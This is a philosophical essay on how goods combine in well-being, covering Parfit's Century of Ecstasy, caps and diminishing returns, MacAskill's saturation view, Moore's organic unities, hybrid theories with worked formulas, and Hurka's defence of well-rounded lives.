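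Parfit and Kraut both rely only on differences in kind. Parfit assumes that each day of the Drab Eternity has the same small value, but holds that no amount of it could be as good as the Century. Kraut believes that enough of some goods is better than any amount of others. He compares the oyster to a student who writes many C papers but is still a worse student than one who writes fewer A papers. He thinks this judgement needs no further explanation, because people know both kinds of good from experience. Crisp offers hedonists something similar. A person who has enjoyed both cold lemonade and *Pride and Prejudice* may judge that no amount of lemonade could match her enjoyment of the novel's wit and portrayal of character.

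Parfit himself raised a difficulty for this view. Most good things lie on fairly smooth continua, such as the one from Mozart through Haydn and lesser composers down to muzak. It is hard to believe that no amount of one kind of music is worth as much as a little of a kind that is barely better. Setting a separate ceiling on the value of each kind raises a related problem, because we would have to say where one kind ends and the next begins.

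The usual choice may also have causes unrelated to value. A reader who pictures endless muzak may imagine being bored by it, even though Parfit stipulates that the Drab Eternity contains nothing bad. Crisp considers an oyster with very strong desires for its own pleasures, and a soul whose desires the angel has changed so that it wants the oyster's life more than Haydn's. He thinks a hedonist must accept that the oyster's life would then be better, and suggests that people may resist this conclusion because they judge it by their own strong preference for a life like Haydn's.

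Another possible cause is that people are bad at imagining large numbers. Parfit thinks that we can imagine a vast population of drab lives, since we can imagine one such life and then only need to imagine that there are very many. The same could apply to drab days. But someone can know that a number is enormous without taking it into account in a judgement. If a person feels the same about an oyster life of a million years and one of a trillion, they may not be responding to the length at all.

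An experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, discussed in Chappell's *Value Holism* (2011), makes this suspicion more plausible. In one trial, people held their hands in very cold water for sixty seconds. In another, they did the same and then kept their hands in for thirty more seconds while the water warmed slightly. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it added half a minute of discomfort. Kahneman and colleagues treat this choice as a mistake. Chappell thinks we should perhaps believe people who say the longer trial was less unpleasant overall. If Kahneman is right, people who prefer Haydn may be neglecting duration in the same way, and their preference would be weak evidence for a ceiling.

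Chappell also thinks that a twenty-five-year-old should prefer dying at seventy-five to an even chance of dying immediately or living to 125. Both options offer an average of fifty more years, but he thinks the preference reflects more than caution about risk, because a hundred more years would not be twice as good as fifty. The later years might be just as good in themselves but matter less if the person could achieve most of what they wanted from life in the earlier ones. This is a plausible case of diminishing returns to time, but it gives no reason to think that a given amount of achievement is worth less to someone who has already achieved a lot.

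### Caps on what one good can add

In *Rethinking the Good*, Larry Temkin evaluates outcomes by separate ideals, such as well-being and equality. One model he proposes caps how much any single ideal can add to an outcome's overall goodness. He is writing about whole outcomes, which usually involve many people, but the same kind of cap could apply to each good in a single life.

Suppose pleasure and achievement each add one point per unit, up to 50 points for each good. Someone with 1,000 units of pleasure and no achievement scores 50, while someone with 30 units of each scores 60. Below the caps, the goods remain perfect substitutes, so Ana can still add up their points in ordinary cases.

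When each good counts only up to a cap, a maximizer raises one good to its cap and then moves on to the next. In the ten-hour example with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, maximizing the linear function meant spending all ten hours on *x*. If neither good counts beyond six units, the best division is six hours for *x* and four for *y*.

A cap on the value of pleasure explains the choice of Haydn better than the choice of the Century. Haydn's life also contains achievement and friendship, so someone who counts these as goods in their own right can rank it above any oyster life if the cap is low enough. But if the Century and the Drab Eternity differ only in how much pleasure they contain, a cap can at best make them equally good, so a hedonist who agrees with Parfit that the Century is better can't use a cap to explain why.

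A sharp cap is also hard to believe. The fiftieth unit of pleasure would add a full point and the fifty-first nothing, and a person above the cap would lose no well-being if some of their pleasure disappeared. A contribution that approaches its limit gradually, such as 50*x*/(*x* + 50), avoids this, because every loss of pleasure then reduces well-being at least slightly. Different goods can also have different limits. Someone could hold that pleasure has a low limit and that knowledge has a high one or none.

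### Variety

The philosopher Franz Brentano used the term *bonum variationis*, the good of variation, for the idea that it is better to combine different goods than similar ones of equal value. William MacAskill gives an example in *The Saturation View* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. A person with an extraordinarily long life can either relive the best possible experience endlessly or have a wide variety of wonderful experiences. He thinks most people would choose variety, even if the repeated experience never became boring.

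Kraut describes a three-year-old who enters a machine that can produce any experience. She asks for an uninterrupted taste of chocolate cake, and she asks for the same thing again every two years. Kraut thinks that her life goes badly because it is so narrow, and that it would be just as deficient if the cake were real.

Diminishing returns can explain these judgements if they apply separately to each kind of experience. Suppose that the value of each kind is the square root of the enjoyment it provides. A hundred units of enjoyment from one kind are then worth 10, while ten units from each of ten kinds are worth about 31.6. The varied life would be as good as the repetitive one even if it contained only a tenth as much enjoyment. But this result depends on how we count kinds. If eating the same cake from a blue plate and from a green plate counted as two kinds of experience, a person could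 greatly improve their life by changing plates. Anyone who explains the value of variety this way therefore also needs some measure of how similar experiences are.

The repetitive lives in these examples also lack other goods. A person who relives one moment for ever learns nothing new, finishes no projects and has no friendships that develop. Someone who adds up pleasure, knowledge, friendship and achievement with no diminishing returns would therefore reject such a life too. A better test would compare two lives that differ only in the variety of their pleasures. The preference for variety is probably weaker in that case, and it is harder to rule out boredom as an influence.

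Another explanation, which Chappell regards as speculative, is that how long an experience seems to last may depend on how much detail the mind represents. The mind might represent a million repetitions of the same moment with something like a ditto mark, so that they feel hardly longer than one. If so, the repetitive life contains less pleasure than it appears to, and each unit of pleasure could still be worth the same.

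MacAskill observes that reaching the South Pole for the first time seems a more valuable achievement than reaching it for the thousandth. But the thousandth arrival may be a lesser achievement, because the route is known and the equipment is better. The difference in value would be evidence of diminishing returns only if the two arrivals were equally great achievements.

### When the next unit adds more

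A further unit of a good can add more than the one before it. In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used this point to criticize the argument that equal incomes maximize total satisfaction because each further dollar brings a person less of it. A collector, for example, may get more satisfaction from the last item, which completes the collection, than from any of the earlier ones.

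Years of life can work in the same way. Chappell imagines having only one year left, which may be too short to achieve anything of great value. Twenty more years could be worth more than twenty times as much if they allowed him to raise a family. He thinks it might be reasonable to risk immediate death for a less than one-in-twenty chance of getting them. Similarly, Parfit points out that it may take many resources just to make a life worth living. This challenges the assumption, common among economists, that resources produce more happiness when they go to people who are worse off.

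Defenders of diminishing returns can reply that stamps, years and resources are only means to the components of well-being. The last stamp in a collection brings a large amount of achievement, but this does not show that a unit of achievement is worth more to someone who already has a lot. If we count completed collections instead of stamps, the tenth may well add less than the first. This reply is reasonable, but the same reasoning weakens the case for diminishing returns, because an opponent can say that the tenth holiday adds less only because it brings less pleasure. We can settle the dispute only if we can measure the good itself separately from its causes.

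A compromise view is that returns rise at first and fall later. Suppose that *h* hours on either of two goods are worth *h*²/(*h*² + 9), so three hours give half the maximum. A person with four hours does best to spend them all on one good, which scores 0.64, against about 0.62 for an even split. With ten hours, an even split is better, scoring 1.47 against 0.92 for spending them all on one good. So even if two people value the same things, it can be best for the one with little time to specialize and for the one with plenty to divide it evenly.

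### From one life to whole populations

MacAskill extends the value of variety from single lives to populations. If digital minds become possible, a civilization could copy its best life as often as its resources allow. Standard theories of what makes a population better, such as those that add up everyone's well-being, rank a world of such copies above an equally large world of varied but slightly worse lives. MacAskill finds this implausible. On the saturation view, what a life or an experience adds to the world depends on both its well-being and how many similar ones exist.

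The view places all possible kinds of experience on a map, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience adds well-being to its own place on the map and to places nearby. A function with a ceiling converts the amount at each place into value, and the world's value is the sum over the whole map. Forethought's essay illustrates this with nine cells and the function *x*/(*x* + 1), so that amounts of 1, 3 and 9 are worth 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and no cell's value reaches 1. One kind of experience affects at most six cells, so a world containing only copies of one experience stays below 6 however many copies there are, while a varied world can approach 9.

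Cosmos Institute's critical essay *Optimization and its Discontents* describes the saturation view as one in which welfare stops accumulating once there are enough similar lives. But MacAskill's function never quite stops rising in any finite world, and he prefers a version in which returns are almost constant until there are very many similar experiences. His replies to comments on *The Saturation View* add that a second identical life is worth almost as much as the first. The essay's main objection is that variety matters because people discover what is valuable by living in different ways, not as an end in itself.

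It is also questionable whether the value of variety within one life extends to variety across lives. Elliott Thornley objects that replacing identical best lives with varied ones makes some people's lives worse and nobody's better. By contrast, a person who gives up some repetitions of their best moment gets a more varied life in return. MacAskill replies that the boundaries between persons may not be morally fundamental, so we should choose across lives as we would within one. Anyone who rejects this reply can value variety in their own life without thinking that a varied population is better.

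MacAskill counts the ceiling as an advantage because it limits which gambles are worth taking, and it does this within a single life too. On the capped function in the table, a certain Century of Ecstasy is worth 667 out of a possible 1,000, so a gamble between a longer ecstatic life and immediate death is better only if the chance of the longer life is more than two in three. On the square-root function, a chance of one in a thousand is enough if the ecstasy would last more than 100 million years.

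The idea that value approaches a limit is hardest to defend for suffering. If the badness of suffering also approaches a limit, then adding a vast amount of suffering and one barely good life to a world that already contains enough similar suffering can make that world better. MacAskill regards the difficulty of handling such worlds as the strongest argument against his view. But if the badness of suffering has no limit, a tiny chance of sufficiently great suffering could outweigh an almost certain future of bliss. A limit within one life would similarly imply that, once someone has been in agony for long enough, another year of it would make their life hardly any worse.

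## Goods that are worth more together than apart

Diminishing returns are one explanation of why an endless supply of mild pleasure seems to make a poor life. Another is that pleasure is worth little to someone who has nothing else. The philosophers' example of the oyster goes back to an argument of this kind in Plato's *Philebus*, a fourth-century BC dialogue about whether pleasure or wisdom is the good.

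### Pleasure without thought and thought without pleasure

Socrates asks Protarchus, who defends pleasure, whether he would spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures. Protarchus says that he would and that he would need nothing else. Socrates then removes from this life everything that requires a mind. Without true opinion, Protarchus would not know that he was enjoying himself. Without memory he could not recall having done so, and without the power of calculation he could not expect to do so later, so he would be living the life of an oyster. Protarchus has no answer to this. He also would not choose a life of perfect knowledge without any pleasure or pain, and he thinks everyone would prefer a life that combines pleasure and wisdom.

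Socrates concludes that neither pleasure nor wisdom is the good, because he assumes that someone who has the good needs nothing more. This does not settle how pleasure and wisdom combine, as Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* helps to show. Eudoxus had argued that pleasure is the highest good, partly because adding it to any other good, such as a just action, makes that good more worthy of choice. Aristotle replies that this shows only that pleasure is *a* good, since every good is more worthy of choice with another good than alone. He adds that Plato used the same kind of argument against pleasure, reasoning that a pleasant life is better with wisdom and that nothing could improve the highest good.

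Ana, who adds up the units, could accept all of this. If pleasure and wisdom are worth 10 each, the combined life is worth 20, more than either of the others. Protarchus makes a stronger claim, that neither one-sided life could seem desirable to anyone. If each one-sided life is worth nothing and the combined life is worth a great deal, adding their values cannot give the right total. But his reaction to the oyster's life is hard to interpret. A creature without memory or foresight cannot look forward to a pleasure or look back on it with satisfaction, so a hedonist can doubt that its pleasures would be the greatest.

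### Organic unities

The philosopher G. E. Moore stated the general principle in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), that we must not assume the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. He called a whole organic when the two differ, and philosophers now speak of organic unities. His example is the awareness of a beautiful object. The object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it, and awareness is also part of many wholes that are worth very little, such as the awareness of something dull. Moore inferred that the great value of being aware of beauty cannot be just the value of awareness plus the value of the object.

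A whole can also be worth less than the sum of its parts. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, gives the example of malicious pleasure. Many people think that when someone is suffering, another person's enjoyment of it makes things worse. But if pleasure is good and suffering is bad, simply adding their values implies that the enjoyment makes things better.

Moore distinguished the parts of a valuable whole from mere means to it. Sleep, for example, is a means to learning, and people might learn just as much without it if the laws of nature were different. But being aware of something is part of being aware of beauty, so nobody could be aware of beauty without it under any laws of nature.

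Suppose a biologist's knowledge of frogs would be worth 5 to her if it bored her, and her pleasure in what she thinks she knows would be worth 5 if it were all false. If knowing about frogs and enjoying that knowledge are together worth 15, the whole is worth 5 more than the sum of its parts.

The claim that two goods are worth more together than apart requires a scale on which it makes sense to add values, and a ranking of lives does not supply one. With a function such as *x* + *y* + *xy*, rescaling can remove the extra value without changing the ranking. But rescaling cannot remove it if each good is worth nothing alone, because in an additive function, a good that adds nothing when the other is absent also adds nothing when the other is present. No additive function can therefore represent a ranking in which the two goods improve a life only when both are present.

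### Where the extra value is

In *Moore in the Middle*, Hurka (2003) distinguishes two readings of Moore's principle, which we can apply to the biologist. On the *holistic* reading, her knowledge and pleasure are still worth 5 each, and the combination has a further value of 5. On the *variability* reading, a part's value changes when it is combined with the other part, so her knowledge might be worth 10 when she enjoys it.

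Moore could accept only the holistic reading, because he thought that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on what it is like in itself and not on its relations to other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) gives his view as a formula, in which parts with values *a* and *b* form a whole whose value "on the whole" is *a* + *b* + *c*, where *c* is the additional value it has "as a whole". The variability reading can always give the same total by adding *c* to the value of one of the parts. The welfare function is therefore the same on both readings, and a maximizer would make the same choice.

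Hurka thinks the readings still differ in how well they explain particular cases. Moore believed that a situation is better on the whole if a vicious person suffers punishment. On the variability reading, the pain of punishment has changed from bad to good, so we should simply be pleased about it. Hurka thinks the right response mixes satisfaction that justice is being done with regret about the pain. This fits the holistic reading, on which the pain is still bad.

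The variability reading seems better in a case from Parfit, in which someone works to preserve Venice and the work succeeds only after he dies. It is natural to say that this success makes his work and his life better. On the holistic reading, the extra value belongs instead to a whole that includes his work, Venice's later existence and the causal connection between them.

Hurka applies the principle to diminishing returns with an example about whooping cranes. Suppose no number of cranes could make up for the absence of humanity. On the holistic reading, each further crane adds the same value, but the cranes as a group have a negative value that grows just fast enough to keep the total below a limit. It is simpler to say that each crane is worth less when there are more of them.

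Other philosophers want a single reading for every case. Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, appeals to a link between values and reasons to argue that even intrinsic value can vary with context. *Two Kinds of Holism about Values* (2007) argues that the parts keep fixed values, on the grounds that this view preserves such a link and avoids multiplying values needlessly. Hurka's cases suggest that neither reading best explains every case.

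### Hybrid theories

Hybrid theories apply Moore's principle to well-being. A life of rolling in the mud could be ideal if only pleasure mattered, and a joyless life could be ideal if only knowledge and achievement mattered. Parfit suggested that each view is half right, and that what is good for someone may be to have knowledge, rational activity, mutual love and awareness of beauty while strongly wanting these things. Each half would then have little or no value without the other.

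In Shelly Kagan's version, in *Well-being as enjoying the good* (2009), well-being consists of enjoying the good. Robert Adams describes it as enjoyment of the excellent. The enjoyment need not come at the same time as the excellence. Woodard discusses Adams's example of someone who is cold, tired and anxious while swimming the English Channel but savours the achievement afterwards.

In other versions, the favourable attitude is closer to desire or commitment. Joseph Raz holds that well-being is mainly success in worthwhile goals. Kraut once proposed that a good life involves loving things worth loving. He imagined a man who hires a crew and a fleet of trucks to knock down as many icicles as possible before they melt, and thought that success would not benefit the man at all. Susan Wolf's theory is about meaning, which she regards as only one element of a good life. She thinks meaning comes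 from active engagement in worthwhile projects, so a thrilling but worthless project does not provide it, and neither does a worthy but boring one.

Hurka (2019), in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, calls a hybrid theory radical if it assigns no value to enjoyment and worth apart from each other, and moderate if it assigns them some. He also points out that the pleasure must be *in* the worthwhile thing. Someone who reads poetry without interest while enjoying a piece of chocolate has both poetry and pleasure, but not the combination that hybrid theorists value.

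So we can't apply a hybrid theory using only the total amounts of pleasure and achievement in a life. Ben, who multiplies the totals, gives Kerry a score of 100. But if all of Kerry's pleasure comes from the magazine, and none from the worthwhile projects, Kerry has little or no well-being on Kagan's theory. A hybrid theorist has to value each activity separately, using both its worth and the person's enjoyment of it, and then combine the results.

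Woodard notes that theories that require both worth and enjoyment usually have just one component, such as enjoyed achievement, unlike theories that list several goods. But he thinks holism is what distinguishes hybrid theories, meaning that how much one factor contributes depends on another. Joint necessity is the extreme case, in which neither factor contributes anything without the other.

A hybrid theory in Woodard's sense does not have to involve objective worth. Jennifer Hawkins, for example, combines a person's mood with their informed preferences. The preferences take priority in ranking possible lives unless the person's mood is below a certain level, in which case mood takes priority because low mood distorts their judgement. Woodard's definition also covers his own example of knowledge and virtue, but it excludes additive functions such as √*x* + √*y*. Since the definition refers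 to amounts of contribution, it relies on a scale of well-being, as Moore's principle does.

### Three formulas for worth and enjoyment

To say that well-being is enjoying the good does not settle how much a little enjoyment of a great good is worth. Let worth and enjoyment each have a maximum of 10. Here are three possible rules for a single activity:

- **Product:** multiply worth by enjoyment, then divide by 10 to keep the same scale.
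- **Minimum:** take whichever of the two is lower.
- **On-off:** count the worth in full if enjoyment is at least 1, and otherwise count nothing.

| Activity | Worth | Enjoyment | Product | Minimum | On-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great achievement, no enjoyment | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Great achievement, slight enjoyment | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Moderate achievement and enjoyment | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
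| Worthless activity, great enjoyment | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cruelty, great enjoyment | −5 | 10 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Cruelty, no enjoyment | −5 | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Cruelty, great distress | −5 | −10 | 5 | −10 | 0 |

All three rules give zero for a great achievement without enjoyment and for great enjoyment of something worthless. They differ over slight enjoyment of a great achievement, which scores 10 under the on-off rule and only 1 under the others. This affects how someone seeking the highest score would divide ten hours if each hour could add one unit either to an activity's worth or to their enjoyment of it. They would spend five hours on each under the product and minimum rules, but one hour on enjoyment and nine on worth under the on-off rule.

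The difference also matters for an objection from Heathwood, which Woodard discusses. Suppose that Miles Davis's music is more worthy of enjoyment than Madonna's, but a friend would be ecstatic at a Madonna concert and would only mildly enjoy Davis. It seems wrong to say that a Davis ticket would benefit the friend more. If Davis scores 10 for worth and 2 for enjoyment, and Madonna scores 3 for worth and 10 for enjoyment, the on-off rule favours Davis by 10 to 3. But the product rule favours Madonna by 30 to 20, and the minimum rule favours her by 3 to 2. Woodard is therefore right that the objection applies only to some hybrid theories. If Madonna scored 1 for worth, though, it would apply to all three rules.

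The rules are least plausible for bad things. On the product rule, a cruel person is worse off the more they enjoy their cruelty. Someone could reply that cruelty is bad for its victims and the world, but does not make the cruel person's own life go worse for them. It would then be better to score cruelty as zero, so that enjoying it brings neither benefit nor harm. If cruelty keeps a negative score, the product rule also implies that great distress about one's own cruelty makes one better off, because two negatives multiply to a positive. Hurka allows that shame at a malicious desire may have some value, since it is a fitting response. But he thinks the badness of the desire may outweigh that value, whereas the product rule makes the whole good. The minimum rule avoids this result, but it gives the same score to cruelty with great enjoyment and cruelty with none. Anyone who uses one of these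 formulas therefore needs separate rules for bad things.

### Whether the parts are worth little alone

Many people reject the zeros in the table. In a case from Hooker that Woodard quotes, Ajay has some success in worthwhile goals and then discovers a drink that he can savour every night before bed. Hooker thinks the drink makes him slightly better off. Hurka cites Sarch's example of a person who cannot feel pleasure or pain because of a genetic fluke, but who achieves many remarkable goals. His life seems better than if he had watched paint dry, also without pleasure.

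A radical hybrid theorist can deny these judgements. Woodard points out that hedonists also have to deny that achievement without enjoyment benefits anyone, and philosophers don't usually consider that a decisive objection to hedonism. Kagan suggests that an achievement without enjoyment may make someone's life better without making the person better off. He also suggests that every sensory pleasure may be a way of enjoying the goodness of one's own body, in which case Ajay's drink would count. But this suggestion would not cover someone's pleasure in counting grains of sand.

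The alternative is to make the theory moderate, for example by adding a fifth of the worth and a fifth of the enjoyment to the product score. A great achievement without enjoyment and a greatly enjoyed worthless activity then score 2 each, while a great achievement with great enjoyment scores 14. But if we add up the scores of all the activities in a life, eight worthless pleasures total 16, more than the enjoyed achievement. So the theory again implies that enough mindless pleasure can make up for having no achievement, and avoiding that implication was one of the reasons for wanting a hybrid theory. To avoid it, a defender of the theory would need to limit how much such pleasures can add in total.

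In a 2019 article, Hurka raises a more fundamental problem. Philosophers usually describe these theories as combining something subjective, such as pleasure, with something objective, such as knowledge. But pleasure as such can't be the relevant part, because then the pleasure of eating chocolate would be enough. The pleasure has to fit its object, and whether it fits doesn't depend on the person's attitude to it. Hurka also regards a fitting attitude as a form of virtue, which objective lists often include. He therefore thinks that the most plausible hybrid theories combine two objective goods.

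Hurka then asks what each of these goods is worth alone. If Tiger Woods had played golf only for the money but had plenty of other pleasures, Hurka thinks his life would still have been considerably better than if he had earned the same money by counting blades of grass. Aristotle presumably enjoyed what he took to be his knowledge of the laws of motion, though his physics was largely false. Hurka thinks this pleasure was significantly good because it was a fitting response to the knowledge Aristotle believed he had.

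If Hurka is right about both cases, there may be no need for an organic unity. A biologist whose knowledge bores her is worse off than one who enjoys it, but she also lacks a fitting pleasure that would be worth 5 by itself, so adding the values already explains why the second biologist is better off, at 10 rather than 5. It is much harder to judge whether the enjoyed knowledge is worth 15 rather than 10. Hurka claims only to have weakened the intuitive case for hybrid theories, not to have refuted them. His argument depends on counting virtue among the things that are good for a person. Someone who thinks a fitting attitude is admirable but not beneficial can still say that the bored biologist is missing more than the sum explains.

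### What one comparison can show

To test for an organic unity between knowledge and enjoyment, we need to value four lives: one with neither, one with only knowledge, one with only enjoyment, and one with both. If the first three are worth 0, 5 and 5, the life with both would be worth 10 if the values simply add up, so a value of 15 would suggest an organic unity. Most thought experiments compare only two lives that differ in one good. *A Dilemma for Reasons Additivity* describes how moral philosophers use similar pairs of cases.

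In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) criticized an inference that philosophers often draw from pairs of cases that differ in only one factor. For example, someone might compare a killing with an otherwise identical case of letting a person die, find both equally wrong, and conclude that the distinction never matters. This inference is sound only if a factor makes the same difference everywhere, as it does when factors add up. If factors combine in another way, the distinction could make no difference in one pair of cases and a large difference in another.

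Well-being works the same way on the product rule. Raising enjoyment from 0 to 10 adds nothing to a worthless activity, adds 10 to a great achievement and subtracts 5 from an act of cruelty. So even if Ajay's drink benefits him, it might benefit a person with no success at anything by a different amount, or not at all.

Kagan's point also gives reason for caution about one of Hurka's arguments. Hurka considers someone who takes pleasure in another person's happiness. He doubts that the other person's really being happy adds any value beyond that of the happiness and the pleasure. He then asks why there should be extra value when people take pleasure in their own knowledge. But the lack of an interaction in the first case does not show that there is none in the second, and Hurka claims only that the comparison is suggestive. Believers in organic unities have the same problem, since an interaction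 between enjoyment and poetry would not show that there is one between enjoyment and golf.

### Counting combinations as goods

Raibley contrasts holism with atomism in *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being*. Atomists try to explain all the facts about well-being by building up from its smallest parts, each of which makes the same contribution in every context. If enjoyment seems worth more in some contexts than in others, they can say that we have not yet found the right parts.

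Fred Feldman's version, which Raibley describes, starts from "basics", or states whose value does not depend on context. If happiness were worthless when undeserved, happiness alone would not be basic, and the basics would be more complex states, such as deserved happiness. Heathwood describes a similar treatment of malicious pleasure, in which merely being pleased is too unspecific to have any value. Being pleased by a friend's success differs in value from being pleased by someone's suffering. Malicious pleasure is then not a bad whole with a good part, so it is not a counterexample to adding up the values of the parts.

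Mathematically, this strategy always works. For two goods and any welfare function W, we can define the value of the combination as

W(*x*, *y*) − W(*x*, 0) − W(0, *y*) + W(0, 0)

The extra value of having two goods together is what remains after we subtract what each adds alone. For the biologist, it is 15 − 5 − 5 + 0 = 5. Listing enjoyed knowledge as a third component worth 5, alongside knowledge and enjoyment, gives the correct total of 15. Listing it at 15 would count the parts twice and give 25. Feldman's approach avoids double counting by using states that don't overlap. Knowledge without enjoyment, enjoyment without knowledge, and enjoyed knowledge would be worth 5, 5 and 15, and the biologist would have only the last.

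Every welfare function can take this form, so saying that well-being is additive in this sense rules nothing out. Ana and Ben could both say they are adding and still disagree about Jerry and Kerry. The substantive question is whether the combination has a value other than zero.

Ben Bradley argues that the atomist's description is more than a trick. If the value of one property depends on whether another is present, he says, then the first was never the fundamental good, and the fundamental good must involve both. Raibley reports a reply by Dale Dorsey and Jens Johansson, who agree that the basic goods must be fundamental but point out that they can be complex or involve relations. Atomists can then accept enjoyed knowledge as a basic good, but this leaves them less to disagree about with holists. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, argues that whether value is additive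 matters only when the wholes and the parts can both exist independently. The worth of an activity cannot exist without the activity, so for many hybrid theories the question may not matter.

Redescription still has drawbacks. Since the items on the list no longer vary independently, trade-off rates between them are hard to interpret. The list also becomes long, because five goods have 26 possible combinations of two or more, and each may need its own formula, whereas a product of the five takes one line. Nor does the list explain why only some combinations have extra value, which atomists and holists both need to explain. Hurka thinks claims of extra value are plausible only when the parts are significantly related, as knowledge is to a fitting pleasure in it.

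If the list is complete, a maximizer chooses the same life under both descriptions. Suppose well-being in the ten-hour example is 0.6*x* + 0.4*y* + 0.1*xy*. The best division is six hours on *x* and four on *y*, which scores 7.6. If someone lists the two goods with their correct separate weights but omits the combination, the maximizer spends all ten hours on *x*, and well-being is only 6.

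## Well-rounded lives, specialized lives and minimum levels

People often praise a life for being well rounded even when they don't think its goods depend on one another. A surgeon who plays the cello and reads Greek seems to have an enviable life, even if the Greek doesn't improve her surgery or her playing. Hurka defended this kind of praise in *The Well-Rounded Life* (1987) and returned to it in a chapter of his book *Perfectionism* (1993). As a perfectionist, he calls the goods perfections, and the two that matter most to him are knowledge and achievement.

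### Why balance bends the curves

A lexical comparison of two perfections gives one priority over any amount of the other. A constant comparison uses a fixed exchange rate, as Ana does. In a balancing comparison, which Hurka defends, the rate depends on how much of each perfection a person already has.

Suppose a scholar has nine units of knowledge and one of achievement, while an engineer has one of knowledge and nine of achievement. Plausibly, another unit of achievement would benefit the scholar more than another unit of knowledge, and the reverse is true of the engineer. If so, the rate at which knowledge trades off against achievement must differ between the two lives. If the two lives are equally good, the indifference curve through them bends towards the origin, so a mix of the two is better than either.

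Hurka's premise concerns only the value of the next unit of a good relative to other goods. He does not need to claim that each further unit of knowledge adds less than the one before. Whether it does depends on the scale used to measure well-being, while the bend in the indifference curves does not depend on that scale.

Hurka concedes that, on a balancing view, a life with immense pleasure and nothing else could in theory still be ideal. In the CES formula, this means that *r* is above zero. The view can still make a complete lack of one good very serious. Sarch describes a person who achieves a great deal but cannot feel pleasure. If he has 100 units of achievement, then on the square-root function a hundredth of a unit of pleasure would benefit him twice as much as another unit of achievement.

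### The dilettante

An obvious worry is that this ideal makes the lives of dilettantes look better than they are. Someone who paints a little, speaks some Italian and has read some philosophy has a well-proportioned life, but it may seem worse than the life of someone who does one thing superbly.

Hurka replies by separating the value of balance from the practical effects of pursuing it. People who spread their effort thinly often achieve less in total, which he calls the dilettante's disadvantage. But focusing on a single pursuit can also reduce the total, which he calls the costs of concentration. He concludes that the best life for most people involves moderate specialization in one good or a few.

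The ten-hour example can show how this works. Suppose that the first three hours on either good yield one unit each, that practice then makes each hour more productive up to the seventh, and that exhaustion sets in after that:

| Hours on one good | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units produced | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 9 | 12 | 14 | 14.5 | 15 |

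With equal weights, the possible divisions into whole hours then have these values:

| Division of hours | Amounts of the two goods | Total | Sum of square roots | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 15 and 0 | 15 | 3.87 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 14.5 and 1 | 15.5 | 4.81 | 14.5 |
| 8 and 2 | 14 and 2 | 16 | 5.16 | 28 |
| 7 and 3 | 12 and 3 | 15 | 5.20 | 36 |
| 6 and 4 | 9 and 4.5 | 13.5 | 5.12 | 40.5 |
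| 5 and 5 | 6.5 and 6.5 | 13 | 5.10 | 42.25 |

With the square-root function, the best timetable is seven hours on one good and three on the other, which is the moderate specialization Hurka recommends. This result depends on both of his practical factors. If the eighth, ninth and tenth hours yielded 3.5, 4 and 4.5 units, so that practice kept raising the yield and exhaustion never lowered it, nine hours and one would be best. If each hour on a good yielded less than the one before, an even split would be best.

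Facts about practice and fatigue are not enough to show that moderate specialization is best, because the answer also depends on how much balance matters. The product form still favours an even split, even though that split has the lowest total in the table.

The square-root function may not satisfy someone who raised the objection about dilettantes. It ranks seven hours on one good and three on the other above an even split, but it ranks the even split well above ten hours on one good. The complete specialist would need more than 26 units, twice the dilettante's total, to have the better life. Hurka can accept this, because he holds that well-roundedness remains an ideal in principle, and that people can have the proportions of a Renaissance life with achievements much more modest than Leonardo's.

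Besides practice, dabblers may miss the value of using some truths to explain others. In an Oxford lecture, Hurka (2024) proposed that knowing a truth is worth more if one has used it to explain other truths. In his simplest model, each known truth is worth one unit, plus one for every other truth it has helped the person explain. Seven unconnected facts are then worth 7. If one of the seven explains the other six, the total is 13. If one explains two others, and each of those explains two more, the total is 17, with 7 for the top truth, 3 for each of the middle two and 1 for each of the bottom four. A specialist's knowledge could therefore be worth more than twice as much as a dabbler's, even if both know the same number of facts.

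Hurka once came across a pond north of Toronto that university biologists were studying in great detail, down to how the water temperature affected each species. Their subject was narrow, but they could explain many facts about it in terms of others. Hurka also thinks that explaining different kinds of fact is worth more than explaining similar ones, so he doesn't conclude that narrower is always better. Newton's laws, for example, are especially illuminating because they cover both falling bodies and planets.

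Kraut, in a review of Hurka's *The Best Things in Life*, objected to an earlier version of this scheme. He argued that if knowledge is better the more it explains, the best intellectual lives belong to theoretical physicists and perhaps a few philosophers, while a biographer of Hitler does much worse. That would be awkward for someone who believes that good lives take many forms. Hurka's lecture contains a partial answer to this objection, because a historian who understands how one battle led to many later events also has explanatory knowledge. But this wouldn't help Kraut's historian, who believes that events in Nazi Germany came from accidental combinations of independent causes.

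### When one value crowds out the rest

Wolf (1982), in *Moral Saints*, argues that a person can have too much moral goodness. She defines a moral saint as someone whose every action is as morally good as possible, and writes that she is glad that neither she nor the people she cares about most are saints. Someone who spends all their time feeding the hungry or raising money for Oxfam has no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve their backhand. Wolf thinks that no single pursuit of this kind is necessary for a good life, but that a life without any of them seems strangely barren.

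On this view, playing the oboe and improving one's backhand can replace each other, but extra moral goodness can't easily replace both. The nested version of the CES formula can represent this, with a high elasticity of substitution among the non-moral pursuits and a low one between those pursuits and moral virtue.

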